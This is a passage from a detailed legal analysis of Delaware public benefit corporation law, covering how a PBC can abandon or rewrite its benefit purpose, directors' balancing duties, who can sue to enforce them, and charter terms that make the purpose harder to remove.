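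A PBC can also sell its business and remain a PBC. Section 271, in the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, requires holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock to authorise a sale of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets, at a meeting with at least 20 days' notice. Written consent under § 228 can replace the meeting. The buyer takes the factories, staff or software, but the benefit purpose stays with the seller, which then holds mostly cash.

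The stockholders can then dissolve that company by another majority vote, once the board has approved. Dissolution is the only one of these steps they can take without the board, and only if every stockholder entitled to vote agrees in writing. The company pays its debts and distributes what remains to its stockholders. A PBC is a for-profit company, and § 278 does not reserve any money for the people the purpose was meant to help.

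A sale of less than substantially all of a company's assets needs no stockholder vote. Suppose a company whose purpose is feeding schoolchildren earns most of its money from office catering. If the school business is below that threshold, the board can sell it and leave the charter unchanged. A stockholder could still object that the sale violated the balancing requirement.

The board can also move the business into a wholly owned subsidiary that is a conventional corporation, without a stockholder vote. But the parent's directors still have to balance the public benefit when they manage the parent's investment in the subsidiary. And because § 271(c) counts a wholly owned subsidiary's assets as the parent's own, selling substantially all of them to an outsider still requires the approval of the parent's stockholders.

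### Keeping the status and changing the purpose

A PBC can replace one benefit purpose with another and remain a PBC, because the general power to amend a charter extends to the company's purposes. The procedure and vote are the same as for deleting the purpose, and there is no special appraisal right.

The school-meals company's charter might say that it exists to provide nutritious meals to schoolchildren. A majority could amend this to "improving people's lives through food". The company would still be a PBC, could still put those letters in its name, and would still report to stockholders on its progress. But almost any food business could meet the new purpose, and the company could plausibly claim to meet it even if it stopped serving schools.

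The law limits how vague a rewritten purpose can be, though it is hard to say how strictly. An amended charter may contain only provisions that would be lawful in a new one, and § 362(a)(1) requires a PBC's charter to identify a "specific" public benefit. A stockholder could argue that the new wording names no specific benefit, and the drafting advice from Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo somewhat supports this argument. But the statute sets no standard for specificity, so a court would have little basis for striking down a vague purpose.

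A company may also have a sensible reason for broad wording, such as leaving room for new products. Outsiders cannot easily tell that motive from a wish to escape the constraint, particularly because both produce the same kind of amendment.

A majority that cares about the company's reputation has a reason to rewrite the benefit purpose rather than remove it, because customers and employees who look only for the PBC label will not notice a difference. Someone who wants to know whether the commitment has weakened has to compare the old charter with the new one. That comparison will not show changes in how the board measures success, because under § 366(b) the board chooses the objectives and standards for the periodic report to stockholders and can revise them without a vote.

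### Does the balancing requirement apply to the decision to leave?

The PBC subchapter does not mention the decision to stop being a PBC. Under Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code, the balancing requirement applies when directors manage or direct the company's "business and affairs".

The statute's wording favours applying the balancing duty to an exit. It makes no exception for charter amendments, and a company remains a PBC until its filing takes effect, so the directors who declare the amendment advisable still have a PBC director's duties. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo add that directors must also balance the competing interests when the company is for sale. If directors must consider the schoolchildren a company exists to benefit before selling it, it would be strange if they could ignore those children when removing them from its purpose.

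The opposing argument relies on § 242(a)(2), which gives corporations a general power to change their purposes. In 2020 the legislature removed the special vote that had restricted PBCs' use of this power. Dropping a benefit purpose will usually harm the benefit, and if that harm alone made the proposal a breach of duty, directors could hardly ever use the power.

These two positions are compatible if balancing means weighing the interests without having to favour any one of them. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo say that the named benefit has no priority over the directors' more general obligations. A board might reasonably conclude that investors will fund the company only as a conventional corporation, and that a bankrupt company would not feed anyone. The balancing requirement probably applies to an exit but seldom prevents one. Section 365(b) protects an informed and disinterested decision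 unless no person of sound judgment would approve it, so a challenge has little chance of succeeding unless the directors had a conflict of interest or gave the benefit no real thought.

Under Section 365(c), a director's stock ownership creates a conflict of interest only where it would in a conventional corporation. So a director whose shares would rise in value along with everyone else's can usually vote to drop public benefit status.

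The balancing requirement binds the board but not the stockholders, so a fund with 10% of the votes can support dropping public benefit corporation status purely because it expects a higher share price.

If a company also plans a sale, it may matter whether it drops its PBC status first. A PBC's directors can turn down the highest bid to protect the public benefit, but directors of a conventional corporation have to seek the best price once it is for sale. Because of this difference, a stockholder would have good reason to ask a court to examine the two decisions together if the company drops its status shortly before an auction.

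### When a controlling stockholder gains

If a controlling stockholder gets something from a decision that the other stockholders do not, courts may apply entire fairness review, which is much more demanding than the business judgment rule. Under entire fairness, the defendants generally have to prove that both the process and the terms were fair. The choice between these standards would often decide a case about a PBC exit.

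The closest guide is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), which concerned a different kind of exit. Tripadvisor and its parent, Liberty TripAdvisor, had decided to convert from Delaware to Nevada corporations. Stockholders sued, arguing that Nevada law would protect the directors and the alleged controller, Gregory Maffei, from future lawsuits, a benefit the other stockholders would not share. The Court of Chancery held that entire fairness applied.

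The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on February 4, 2025. It applied the business judgment rule because the plaintiffs had not alleged any existing or threatened litigation, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court, Holds Business Judgment Review Applicable* (2025). Jones Day's *Delaware Court Applies Business Judgment Review to Reincorporation* (2025) reports that the court treated timing as a "key factor" in judging whether the benefit was material. The plaintiffs had not identified any legal claim the move would weaken or any transaction that would follow it. The court found the effect of Nevada law on unspecified future decisions too speculative to count.

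Like the Tripadvisor move, a PBC exit benefits directors and controllers by removing a risk of future suits, because it ends the balancing requirement those suits would enforce. Under *Maffei*, protection from suits that nobody has threatened is unlikely to trigger entire fairness review. Any rise in the share price benefits all stockholders in proportion to their holdings. An exit not tied to another deal would therefore probably get business judgment review, even if a controlling stockholder had pushed for it.

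The result could be different if stockholders had already brought a balancing suit, or were about to, when the controller arranged the exit. The Delaware law firm Morris James describes a later Chancery case in which a company's controller and its chief financial officer had allegedly spent company money on themselves. The plaintiff alleged that, to avoid liability, they merged the company into a limited liability company whose agreement waived all fiduciary duties. The court refused to dismiss the claim. It applied *Maffei* and considered whether the change reduced the risk of litigation over past conduct or only over future conduct, and how far that risk had developed.

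#### The 2025 changes to § 144

Soon after *Maffei*, the legislature amended § 144 to give controlling stockholders clearer ways to protect a transaction from challenge. The amended section covers transactions between the company and its controller, and transactions that give the controller a financial or other benefit "not shared with the corporation's stockholders generally".

A controlling stockholder is someone who has a majority of the votes in board elections or the right to choose a majority of the board. Someone with at least a third of the votes also qualifies if they have managerial authority and power equivalent to a majority holder's.

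For most such transactions, any one of three things is enough to defeat a fiduciary claim:

- A committee of at least two disinterested directors, with power to negotiate and to say no, approves the transaction in good faith and without gross negligence.
- The transaction is conditional from the time of the vote on the approval of disinterested stockholders, and a majority of the votes they cast are in favour.
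- The transaction is fair to the company and its stockholders.

If the controller is taking the company private, the first two must both be met unless the transaction is fair. Deleting a benefit purpose alone is not a going-private transaction, because the other stockholders keep their shares. A merger that removes the purpose and cashes them out may well be one.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amended Section 144 on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144's Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026). A post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance accordingly advises companies to get approval from disinterested directors, disinterested stockholders or both for their dealings with controllers.

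It is less clear whether § 144 would also defeat a suit to enforce the balancing requirement. The section protects against claims "based on" a breach of fiduciary duty. A stockholder could argue that balancing is a separate statutory duty and that no committee can excuse a failure to do it. But § 365(b) describes when a balancing decision satisfies a director's fiduciary duties, which suggests that balancing is part of those duties. The defendants probably have the stronger argument. Either way, § 144(d)(6) preserves claims that the company did not follow the procedures in the DGCL or its own charter, so committee approval would not protect an exit that lacked the necessary stockholder vote.

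The 2026 amendments also did not change these rules. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) describes "three targeted changes" to §§ 242, 275 and 312, none of which affects mergers, conversions or § 144.

### A worked example

Suppose a private PBC has 10 million shares of a single class, each with one vote. Its founder owns 5.1 million of them (51%). The board consists of the founder, two executives and two outside directors. The charter names school meals as the benefit purpose and contains no extra protection for it. Directors' terms are not staggered, the company does not use cumulative voting, and stockholders can act by written consent.

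On Monday, the founder asks the board to drop the company's benefit purpose to attract new investors. The directors discuss how this would affect the company's finances and the schools it serves. The resolution passes by three votes to two, with the founder and the executives in favour and the outside directors against.

That evening, the founder signs a written consent for 5.1 million shares, more than the 5,000,001 votes the amendment needs, and delivers it to the company. On Tuesday the company files its certificate, which states that stockholders approved the change by consent. If the filing office processes it quickly, the company may be a conventional corporation by midday. The company then notifies the holders of the other 4.9 million shares in writing.

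| Step | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Board resolution | Three of the five directors, until the founder replaced them |
| Stockholder approval | The founder |
| Filing | The board, if its resolution reserved a right to abandon the amendment, or a court |
| Notice to other stockholders | No one, because the amendment has already taken effect |

If one of the executives had sided with the outside directors, the resolution would have failed. The founder could then have used the same 51% to remove the three opponents and fill the board with supporters. The board's rejection would have delayed the exit, perhaps by only a few days.

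The other stockholders could not have blocked the amendment even if they had all known about it. Under the two-thirds rule that applied until July 2020, the founder would have needed support from the holders of another 1,566,667 shares. The schools and the children had no vote under either rule.

Minority holders who together own at least 200,000 shares, or 2% of the total, could try to bring a balancing suit. They might have sought an injunction before the filing, but only if someone had told them about the plan. After the filing, they would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest or made an uninformed or irrational decision. The board's discussion of the schools would weaken their case, and so would *Maffei*, because the founder gained nothing that the other stockholders did not share. The minority holders would have no right to make the company buy their stock.

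Suppose that the founder also owns a catering business, and that the exit is meant to let the company sell its kitchens to that business cheaply. The founder would receive a benefit that the other stockholders do not share, and § 144 would apply to the sale and probably to the exit. The two outside directors could form a committee with the power to reject the deal. Alternatively, the founder could make the deal conditional on a vote of the disinterested stockholders. If 3 million of their shares were voted, 1,500,001 votes in favour would be enough. The founder would largely control the choice between the committee and the vote, so the minority might never get to vote.

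## What directors must do and who can sue them

A PBC's directors must balance three sets of interests, but they decide how much weight to give each, and courts accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it. Only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance. In an unlisted company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares, while in a listed company $2 million of stock is enough. If they win, they will probably get a court order rather than money. The Court of Chancery issued its first written decision on these duties in July 2026 and dismissed the suit before trial.

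### The three interests

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code requires the board to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people "materially affected" by what the company does, and the public benefit that the charter names.

The statute does not define "materially affected". Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo give employees, creditors, customers and suppliers as examples. A company whose purpose is feeding schoolchildren therefore has to consider its cooks and the farmers who supply it, as well as the children.

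Section 365(a) does not rank the interests or set a method for comparing them. The board must consider each one but can decide how much weight it deserves, according to a guide to PBC acquisitions by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2023). The school-meals company could spend half its profits on cheaper meals, or a twentieth, and either could count as balancing. It would have more trouble defending a decision to stop trying to feed schoolchildren while that purpose was still in its charter.

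The duty also protects investors. A stockholder can complain that the directors sacrificed too much financial return for the public benefit, or that they neglected it.

### When a court will accept the board's decision

Under § 365(b), a director who makes a balancing decision has satisfied their fiduciary duties if the decision meets these conditions:

- **Informed.** Delaware law generally expects directors to gather the material information reasonably available to them before they decide.
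- **Disinterested.** A director fails this condition by, for example, having a personal financial stake in the outcome or receiving a material benefit that other stockholders do not get.
- **Not irrational.** The decision must not be one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe this as a statutory business judgment rule. Courts applying it look mainly at how the directors reached their decision. Suppose the school-meals board reads a report on closing its rural kitchens, discusses the children who would lose their meals, and closes the kitchens anyway to save money. A court would almost certainly uphold that decision, even if the judge thought it was a bad one.

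Section 365(b) also provides that directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by what the company does. The board must take the children's interests into account, but it owes that duty to the company and its stockholders, so the children cannot enforce it.

### What the 2020 amendments added

The 2020 amendments rewrote § 365(c) to settle two questions about directors' personal exposure.

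Directors who balance interests must often choose between stockholders and other people, which raised the question of whether a director who owns stock has a conflict of interest. Owning stock now creates a conflict only if it would in a conventional corporation.

Under § 365(c), a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance interests as the statute requires has not acted disloyally or in bad faith for the purposes of §§ 102(b)(7) and 145, unless the charter provides otherwise. Section 102(b)(7) allows a charter to free directors from damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or ones made in bad faith. Section 145 governs when the company can cover a director's legal costs. Morrison & Foerster's *Delaware Legislature Passes Amendment On Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) says that supporters of the form had asked for clearer liability rules, partly to encourage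 qualified people to serve on boards.

If the charter contains the usual exemption, directors with no conflict of interest could probably ignore the public benefit entirely and still owe no damages. A company that wants its directors to face more risk has to write that into its charter.

### What balancing permits in a sale

Balancing matters most when someone offers to buy the company. Gadinis told the Associated Press that a public benefit charter is meant to avoid situations such as a Twitter board distrusting Elon Musk but being unable to refuse his price.

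Suppose Twitter had been a PBC with open public debate as its benefit purpose, and two bidders had wanted to buy it. One offered $50 a share and planned to abandon the site's rules on abuse. The other offered $45 and promised to keep them. The directors of a conventional corporation would have to take the $50. As Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wrote of such sales, "Dollars for stockholders is the only end that may be considered". A PBC's directors could take the $45, or turn down both offers, if they had informed themselves and had nothing personal to gain.

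The directors could also accept the $50 offer. Section 365 permits directors to favour the public benefit over the price but rarely requires them to. A PBC board that preferred the money would only need to show that it had first considered users and public debate.

There is some reason to think that real boards would prefer the money. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023), in *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders Under The Bus*, concluded that Twitter's leaders considered only shareholders' interests and their own when they negotiated the sale, and disregarded stakeholders. The study did not accuse them of breaching their duties, as the National Law Review's *The Horror! The Horror!* (2023) pointed out. It criticized them because doing their duty conflicted with Twitter's public commitments to stakeholders. A PBC's directors could not use such a conflict as an excuse. And if they stood to receive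 special payments from the sale, they might not count as disinterested, in which case § 365(b) would not protect them.

### The first court ruling

*Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026) concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower's agreements with its own lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash on January 31, 2025, and it was running short. Two of those lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, already owned 25.5% of its common stock. The day before the deadline, they offered MPower $20 million.

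In return, the lenders wanted the right to convert nearly $109 million of existing debt into stock at $2.04 a share, a price they later raised to $2.25. Investors in the company's last funding round, in 2021, had paid $15.50. Conversion would give the lenders almost 85% of the company and reduce everyone else's combined stake from 74.5% to about 15%.

MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no ties to the lenders. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, who looked for a better offer. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to object and asked for a stockholder vote. The committee approved the deal without a vote on March 28, 2025. Stockholders who owned nearly 30% of the company then sued the committee for breach of duty and the lenders for aiding the breach.

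#### What the court decided

The plaintiffs relied on the rule that directors who sell control must seek the best available price. Vice Chancellor Cook held that a PBC's directors have no such duty, because it would contradict the balancing requirement.

It was still unclear how closely a court should examine such a sale. Courts review a conventional corporation's sale of control more strictly than an ordinary business decision, and ask whether the directors acted reasonably. Cook thought a version of this stricter review might still apply to PBCs, in which case a court would ask whether the directors' balancing fell within a range of reasonableness. The point remains open because Cook found that § 365(b) protected the committee in any case.

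The plaintiffs had made that finding easy. They conceded that the committee members were disinterested and had not been grossly negligent. In their complaint, they alleged only that the financial adviser should have searched harder for a better deal. That claim concerned the stockholders' financial interests, not the other two interests to be balanced. They argued for the first time in a brief that the committee had not balanced the interests at all, and they offered no facts to support this.

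Cook added that the claim would "almost certainly" also have failed under § 144, the safe harbor for transactions that disinterested directors approve. So a PBC's board may have two statutory defenses to the same claim.

#### How far the ruling reaches

The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing*, including the nonprofit Educational Testing Service, sued over money and did not claim that the deal harmed students or betrayed MPower's purpose. No Delaware court appears to have decided a suit brought to protect a benefit purpose, or to have ruled after a trial on whether a board balanced competing interests properly. Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, posted on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, treats the ruling as the court's first on public benefit corporations, 13 years after the legislature created the form.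 Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* also calls the case law scarce.

Part of Cook's reasoning could make a suit about the purpose harder to win. Cook wrote that plaintiffs who say directors did not reasonably inform themselves must allege this about "the three interests" in § 365(a). Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) takes this to mean all three. On that reading, directors who studied the price carefully but never thought about the students would count as informed. This seems strange for a statute that requires balancing, and it is hard to reconcile with Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's view that a plaintiff need only allege a failure to pursue one interest. Because the MPower plaintiffs had alleged nothing about students or the public benefit, a later court could treat the question as undecided.

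Cook also interpreted the "sound judgment" condition as a test for waste, which a plaintiff meets only if the company received essentially nothing for what it gave. MPower received a loan it needed, so there was no waste. But this test is poorly suited to neglect of a public benefit. If the school-meals company drops its schools and earns more by selling lunches to banks, it has wasted nothing in this sense, and a plaintiff would have to show instead that the directors had a conflict of interest or had not informed themselves.

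### Who can sue

Section 367 bars any suit to enforce the balancing requirement unless the plaintiffs, alone or together, own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company has shares listed on a national exchange, they need the lesser of 2% and shares with a market value of $2 million.

Until 2020 the section covered only derivative suits, and provided that stockholders above the threshold "may maintain" one (Delaware Code, *Derivative suits*, 2019). It now covers "individual, derivative or any other type of action", so a small stockholder cannot avoid the threshold by suing in their own name.

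The $2 million alternative matters only for listed companies worth more than $100 million, because 2% of $100 million is $2 million. The table assumes that every share has the same value and vote.

| Value of the company | Stock needed if unlisted | Stock needed if listed | Listed threshold as a share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $100 million | $2 million | $2 million | 2% |
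| $1 billion | $20 million | $2 million | 0.2% |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $2 million | 0.0004% |

In an unlisted PBC worth $500 billion, the plaintiffs must together own $10 billion of stock. Perhaps a few founders and large investors hold that much, and they are the people most likely to influence the board already. If employees each held $1 million of stock, 10,000 of them would have to join the suit, compared with two if the company were listed.

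A plaintiff needs fewer shares in a listed company as the share price rises. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. At that price, a plaintiff would need 24,097 shares to hold $2 million worth, and at $166 they would need 12,049. Two million dollars is a lot of money for most individuals, but not for a pension fund or a wealthy donor.

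Listing also lets an outsider buy the right to sue. A charity worried about a listed PBC could buy $2 million of its stock, or find sympathetic stockholders who together held that much. Section 367 leaves the ordinary conditions for derivative suits in place. Under § 327, a derivative plaintiff must generally have owned stock when the disputed decision was made, so the charity would have to buy in advance. The plaintiff must also first ask the board to act, or show that asking would be futile because the directors could not judge the request impartially.

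How to count the 2% is less clear when some shares carry more votes than others. Under § 212(a) of the Delaware Code, a majority or other proportion of the stock means that proportion of the votes. Applied literally to § 367, this rule could prevent holders of non-voting stock in a private company from reaching 2%, however much they owned. The $2 million test avoids the problem because it measures market value.

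### Who cannot sue

The threshold and § 365(b) together exclude most of the people a benefit purpose is supposed to help. Unless they also own enough stock, none of the following can enforce the balancing requirement:

- employees, including those who hold options they have not exercised
- customers and users
- people whom the company's products or operations harm
- the intended beneficiaries, such as the schoolchildren
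- suppliers, lenders and neighbours
- charities and certifiers such as B Lab
- directors who lost the vote on the board

These people keep their other legal rights. A customer can still sue over a dangerous product, and a worker over unpaid wages. Section 365(b) bars only claims that rest on the benefit provisions. A user harmed by a chatbot might have a good negligence claim, but could not win by arguing that the developer's directors had given too little weight to humanity's interests.

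If a PBC's only stockholder is a parent company whose board is happy to neglect the PBC's purpose, the PBC has no other stockholder who could sue. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo think a stockholder of the parent might be able to bring a "double derivative" suit on the subsidiary's behalf, and that this might even get around the 2% rule. But they think existing case law may make such a suit largely impractical.

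### What a successful plaintiff could get

A winning plaintiff would usually get only an injunction, a court order requiring the company to do something or stop doing it. According to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, damages are not available unless the directors had a traditional conflict of interest. A court could block a sale until the board had properly considered the public benefit. It would be less likely to decide whether the sale goes ahead, because the statute leaves the board to weigh the competing interests. The board might therefore approve the same sale after reconsidering it.

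If a director had a conflict of interest, for instance because they sold company assets cheaply to their own business, a court could award damages. In a derivative suit, damages go to the company, so the schoolchildren would receive nothing directly and the plaintiffs would benefit only through the value of their shares.

Stockholders who cannot get damages from directors sometimes sue a buyer or lender for helping the directors breach their duties. Cook's ruling makes that harder at a PBC. Sections 102(b)(7) and 144 shield directors from liability but may still allow claims against other parties. Section 365(b) instead treats the directors as having satisfied their duties, so no one else can be liable for aiding a breach. Sidley advises companies to consider this wider protection when planning deals.

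Timing is very important because an injunction is the main remedy, and a court can stop a deal much more easily than it can undo one. The MPower plaintiffs sued in August 2025, more than four months after the committee approved the financing. The court refused to speed up the case, and the plaintiffs dropped their request for an injunction at the hearing in April 2026.

### How stockholders can get evidence

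#### The company's own reports

Section 366 requires the company to report at least every two years on its public benefit and on the interests of the people it materially affects. The report must contain the board's objectives, the standards the board uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did.

The report could give a plaintiff a starting point. If the school-meals company set out to serve 10 million meals and served 2 million, its report should show the gap. But missing a target does not prove that the board failed to balance the interests it must consider, since it may have had good reasons to spend less. The board could also make the figures look better by counting meals served anywhere, not just in schools. A decision made just after one report might go unreported for nearly two years.

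#### Inspecting records under § 220

Section 220 gives every stockholder a right to inspect certain company records for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a stockholder. Someone with a single share can therefore ask for board minutes, even though they could not sue over what the minutes contain.

The legislature narrowed stockholders' right to inspect corporate records on March 25, 2025. Courts had allowed some stockholders to see emails and text messages, according to Farrell Fritz's *Dexit Strategy*. The amended section limits inspection mainly to a list of formal records. The most useful of these for a balancing suit are the minutes of board and committee meetings, the materials directors received for their decisions, and questionnaires about directors' independence.

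The stockholder must describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity", and the records must specifically relate to that purpose. The company can black out unrelated passages and require confidentiality. If it refuses, or does not reply within five business days, the stockholder can go to the Court of Chancery.

The court can order a company to produce other records only in limited circumstances. If the company has no board minutes, the court can order it to produce their functional equivalent. Otherwise, the stockholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) raised the possibility that this exception would swallow the rule. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that later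 cases have kept § 220 a viable tool for stockholders, but that companies with thorough board records will benefit most from the new limits.

The law firm Akerman advises PBC boards to make sure their minutes reflect the balancing of all three interests. Minutes that do not mention the benefit purpose are probably the best evidence a plaintiff could find. But a careful lawyer can easily add a paragraph on the purpose, and a stockholder who suspects that the discussion was a formality will now find it harder to get the emails that might prove it.

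The MPower plaintiffs did not use § 220. When they argued that they lacked the records to show a failure to balance, Cook replied that they could have asked for them. Future plaintiffs will presumably inspect the records before suing, which takes time they may need to stop a deal.

The corporation may also object that a stockholder with less than 2% of the shares has no reason to investigate a breach they cannot sue over. The stockholder could answer that the records would help them vote or persuade others to join a suit. Section 220 does not address this objection.

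### Who else could enforce the purpose

#### The benefit enforcement proceeding

Under the model legislation that B Lab promotes, a benefit corporation's purpose is enforceable only through a "benefit enforcement proceeding." The company can start one, as can a director, holders of 2% of a class of its shares, holders of 5% of its parent company, and anyone else named in its articles or bylaws. States that follow the model vary in the details.

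This gives more people the right to sue than Delaware law does. A director who loses a vote can sue without owning any stock. The owners of a parent company have an express right to sue, even if the parent holds all of the subsidiary's stock. A company can also give the right to an outsider, such as a charity or an employees' association. Delaware's § 367 has no similar provision.

The model legislation helps beneficiaries little more than Delaware law does. They have no right to sue unless the company chooses to give them one, and the model generally rules out damages for failing to create a public benefit. For a large listed company, Delaware may let more shareholders sue, because they can qualify by holding $2 million in stock instead of 2% of the shares, an option the model lacks.

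#### The attorney general

The subchapter on PBCs gives the state no power to enforce a benefit purpose. Under § 284, which covers corporations generally, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers, according to FindLaw. The Delaware Code's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings* (2016) shows that an older version also let the attorney general act "upon the relation of a proper party", meaning at the request of an outsider with a suitable interest. The current text refers only to a motion by the attorney general.

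Courts generally look for a sustained course of fraud, immorality or lawbreaking before they find an abuse of a charter, as Vice Chancellor Marvel observed in *Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People* (Marvel, 1954). In that case, the attorney general tried to shut down a segregationist group that had organised a school boycott. The court found that the group had exceeded its charter and had taken an active part in efforts to break the school attendance laws, but it refused a preliminary injunction, partly because the boycott was no longer a threat.

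The most useful precedent for acting against a sham PBC is an earlier case described in Marvel. The Decimo Club had organised as a nonprofit although making profits was a conspicuous object of its existence, and the court revoked its charter. One could argue that a company abuses the PBC form in the same way if it adopts a benefit purpose it never intended to pursue. But a PBC is openly for-profit, so evidence that it sought profits would prove very little. The attorney general would need evidence that the stated purpose was a pretence from the start.

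Revocation is also a bad way to protect a purpose, because the company must then wind up. The school-meals company would stop serving meals altogether. Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) calls revocation a rare remedy for severe and continual crimes. Its example is Backpage, a website that repeatedly advertised prostitution and child exploitation. In that case, Delaware used a similar law that covers limited liability companies. The attorney general's agreements with OpenAI have a different basis, since a nonprofit controls that company.

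### Can stockholders be trusted to enforce a duty they can remove?

Only stockholders can sue under § 367, and a majority of the stockholders' votes, together with the board, can delete the public benefit purpose. Critics can fairly call the duty weak for this reason. In most legal arrangements that protect someone, that person or a public official can enforce the protection. Here, the only people who can sue belong to a group that would often gain from letting the duty lapse.

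Suing to enforce the public benefit purpose takes far less stock than removing it from the charter. In an unlisted company with 100 million shares and one vote per share, holders of 2 million shares can sue, while removing the purpose takes 50,000,001 votes. The difference is even greater in a large listed company. A minority that cares about the purpose can therefore enforce it against a majority that doesn't, but only while the purpose remains in the charter.

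A stockholder's suit may achieve little if the majority can quickly end the company's PBC status. Suppose a founder with 51% of the votes makes a school-meals PBC stop supplying schools, and a holder of 2% of the shares sues. If the founder also controls the board, the company can amend its charter by written consent within days to drop PBC status. An order requiring the board to balance stockholder and public interests in future would then have little effect. A claim about the earlier decision might survive, but no court has ruled on this for a PBC. At a listed company with no controlling stockholder, the board would normally need to call a meeting and win approval from holders of a majority of the stock, which takes weeks at least and attracts attention. A suit there could force the board to choose between honouring the company's purpose and publicly asking stockholders to remove it, and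 some boards would choose to honour it.

Minority shareholders must also want to sue, and ordinary investors have no financial reason to. Plaintiffs pay for the case, and if they win, the company may spend more on the public benefit and their shares may fall in value. The most likely plaintiffs are foundations, employees with large holdings, and funds that bought the stock because of the company's purpose. The lower threshold for listed companies makes it easier for them to sue, but Weil counts only about two dozen Delaware PBCs that are listed or about to be.

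The lenient test in § 365(b) is probably a greater weakness than the overlap between those who can sue and those who vote. Even if the legislature let every schoolchild sue, § 365(b) would defeat nearly all of their claims, provided the directors had no conflict of interest and had discussed the children before deciding. Letting more people sue would achieve little unless the legislature also made the test stricter.

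The duty may have some effect without lawsuits. *A Strong First Step* (2025), a law review article, argues that corporations often behave as if their directors had a fully enforceable duty to maximise profits, although courts rarely punish those who don't. Changing the rule might therefore change behaviour, even if courts defer just as much to balancing decisions. This is plausible, particularly for directors who already want to pursue the purpose and need an answer for impatient investors. It is less plausible for directors who have lost interest in the purpose, because they can satisfy the law with a short discussion and a paragraph in the minutes.

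## Charter terms and special shares that make the purpose harder to remove

The default majority vote is a minimum. A PBC's charter can require a larger vote to change the company's benefit purpose, or the consent of a particular class of stock, a trust or a foundation. Many such terms cover charter amendments but not mergers or conversions, and Delaware courts read them literally. The people who hold a veto can also agree to waive it, lose their positions or sell their shares. Two Harvard researchers argued in 2026 that a guardian whom investors cannot remove may damage both the company and its mission.

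### Requiring a higher vote

Section 102(b)(4) lets a charter require more votes than the DGCL does for any corporate action, whether from all the stockholders, one class of them or the directors. The section does not let a charter lower the statutory vote.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares with one vote each, and its charter requires 80% of the outstanding stock to approve any change to the benefit purpose. A proposal needs 80,000,000 votes, so holders of 20,000,001 shares can block it. Under Section 242(b)(4) of the Delaware Code, a company can alter or repeal a higher-vote clause only by the higher vote that the clause requires. A founder with 51 million shares therefore could not delete the 80% clause by an ordinary majority and then delete the purpose the same way.

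Unvoted shares count against the proposal here too, so it fails if the holders of only 79 million shares vote, even if they all support it. An 80% clause may be close to permanent at a listed company with many small investors.

Such a clause is much easier to add than to remove. Section 242(b)(4) requires no special vote to adopt one, so the board and the holders of 50,000,001 shares can add it. A founder who still holds a majority of the shares can therefore bind the people who later buy those shares.

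The clause obstructs sensible changes as well as harmful ones, and a holder of just over 20% could demand something in return for agreeing to either. The protection it gives can also weaken as the company issues more shares. A foundation with 21 million of the 100 million shares can block a change alone. If the company then issues 10 million new shares to other investors, blocking a change takes 22,000,001 shares, and the foundation can no longer do it alone.

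Section 242(b)(4) also protects clauses that require a larger vote of the directors. If a charter requires four of five directors to propose a change of purpose, a founder and two executives need the vote of at least one of the two outside directors. But a founder with a majority of the stockholder votes can usually replace an outside director, so this clause works best alongside one of the tools below.

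### Other tools, and who controls them

| Tool | Who can block a change | Who can lift the block |
|---|---|---|
| Higher vote | Any stockholders with enough shares between them | The required supermajority |
| Class of stock with a consent right | Holders of that class | The proportion of the class that the charter specifies |
| Share held by a trust or foundation | The trustees or the foundation's board | The same people, or whoever can replace them or end the arrangement |
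| Right to elect directors | The directors whom the class elects | Those directors, or the class if it elects others |
| Stockholder agreement under § 122(18) | The stockholder who signed it | That stockholder and the company's board |

#### A class with a consent right

A charter can create a class of stock and forbid the company to change its purpose without that class's approval. The school-meals company might issue such shares to its founders and a children's charity. Because the charter would expressly give these holders the right to block a change, they would not need the argument that failed for the Fox and Snap stockholders.

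The drafter must consider who will own the class later. If the company can issue more of these shares, it can give them to people who favour an exit. Section 242(b)(2) gives a class a vote on increasing its authorised shares but lets the charter waive that vote, so a company that wants a durable veto should leave out the waiver. Holders may also sell to someone who wants the purpose removed. A charter can deter this by converting the shares into ordinary common stock on sale, but then the class shrinks with every sale and may disappear.

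#### A share held by a trust or foundation

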